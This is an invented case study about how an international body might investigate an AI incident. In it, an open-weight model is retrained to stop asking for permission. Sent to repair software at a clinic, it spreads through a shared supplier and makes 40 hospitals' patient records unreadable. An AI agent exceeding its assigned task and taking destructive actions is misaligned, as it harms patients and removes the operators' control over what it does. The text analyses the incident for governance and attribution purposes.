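Hospitals are a realistic target for AI-enabled attacks. In an August letter, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies named them among the services at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026).

In this invented case, a developer in state A has published the parameters of its model. A small company in state B, which is hostile to A, sells automated network maintenance. It retrains the model to stop asking for permission, runs it on rented servers in state C, and tells it to repair outdated software at a clinic in state D. The agent spreads through a shared supplier to 40 hospitals and makes their patient records unreadable. Nobody intended this, but at first investigators know only that the hospitals can't read their records. All four states belong to the body.

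The first day goes the same way at first, whatever B decides:

1. **Hours 0 to 4:** Doctors need their systems back, so D's cyber agency copies the disks and memory of six machines before technicians rebuild the rest.
2. **Hour 5:** Network records point to a server in C. D requests an inquiry, and the body orders the hosting company to preserve its records.
3. **Hour 8:** The hosting company copies the server's disk and memory, then disconnects it. The disk contains the altered model, its instructions and a transcript.
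4. **Hour 9:** Rental records name the company in B, and D warns B's government. A second server that the company rented elsewhere in C is still attacking hospitals.
5. **Hour 10:** A's government publicly blames B, and B's government replies that the model came from A. Both privately deny ordering an attack.

Within a week the causes team matches the altered model's parameters to the published ones. Anyone could have downloaded the original before the incident, so the match does not depend on trusting A. A laboratory in a neutral country then builds a copy of the hospital network and gives each version of the model the instruction found on the server 200 times. The altered model spreads beyond the clinic in 31 runs and the original in 2:

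31 ÷ 200 = 15.5%

2 ÷ 200 = 1%

The retraining therefore made the failure much more likely, though the original model could also cause it.

**If B cooperates**, its police reach the company at hour 14 and shut down the second server. Investigators get the company's computers, training files and staff messages. The messages show that managers wanted to save the cost of approving each repair, and nobody mentions hospitals. B could have tampered with these files, so the team compares them with evidence outside B's control. The instruction on the company's laptop matches the one on the server in C, and the clinic in D has its own copy of the maintenance contract. The developer in A supplies test records showing that it knew the original model sometimes exceeded its task and that it had warned users. B's experts attend the reruns and may comment on the draft report.

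**If B refuses**, the second server runs until investigators in C find it at hour 60. They still have the altered model, the reruns and the clinic's contract, which make an accident look plausible. But an attacker could also use a real maintenance contract as cover and deliberately give a harmless instruction. Without the training files, nobody can tell whether the company altered the model or downloaded it already altered. Someone might also have stolen the company's account.

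| Question | Finding if B cooperates | Finding if B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| What disabled the hospitals? | An altered copy of the model from A: almost certain | The same |
| Who altered the model? | The company in B: almost certain | Not established |
| Who ran the agent? | The company: almost certain | Someone using the company's account: almost certain. The company itself: likely |
| Did anyone intend the harm? | Very unlikely | Not established |
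| Did B's government order it? | Very unlikely | Not established |
| Did B try to stop the attack? | Yes, within five hours of D's warning | No visible action in the 51 hours before C stopped it |

With B's help, the final report could appear in about six months. D's hospitals could then claim damages from the company, and the developer could make the original model less likely to exceed its task. B's government would have good evidence that it had not attacked anyone.

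If B refused, it would lose that evidence, and the report would record that B had broken its duty to give access and had known about the attack from hour 9 without visibly trying to stop it. D could use the second finding to argue that B had failed in its duty to prevent harm from its territory, although B would probably reply that the servers were in C. The report could not support A's claim that B had attacked the hospitals. A might repeat the claim anyway, but other governments would have a published reason not to join any retaliation.
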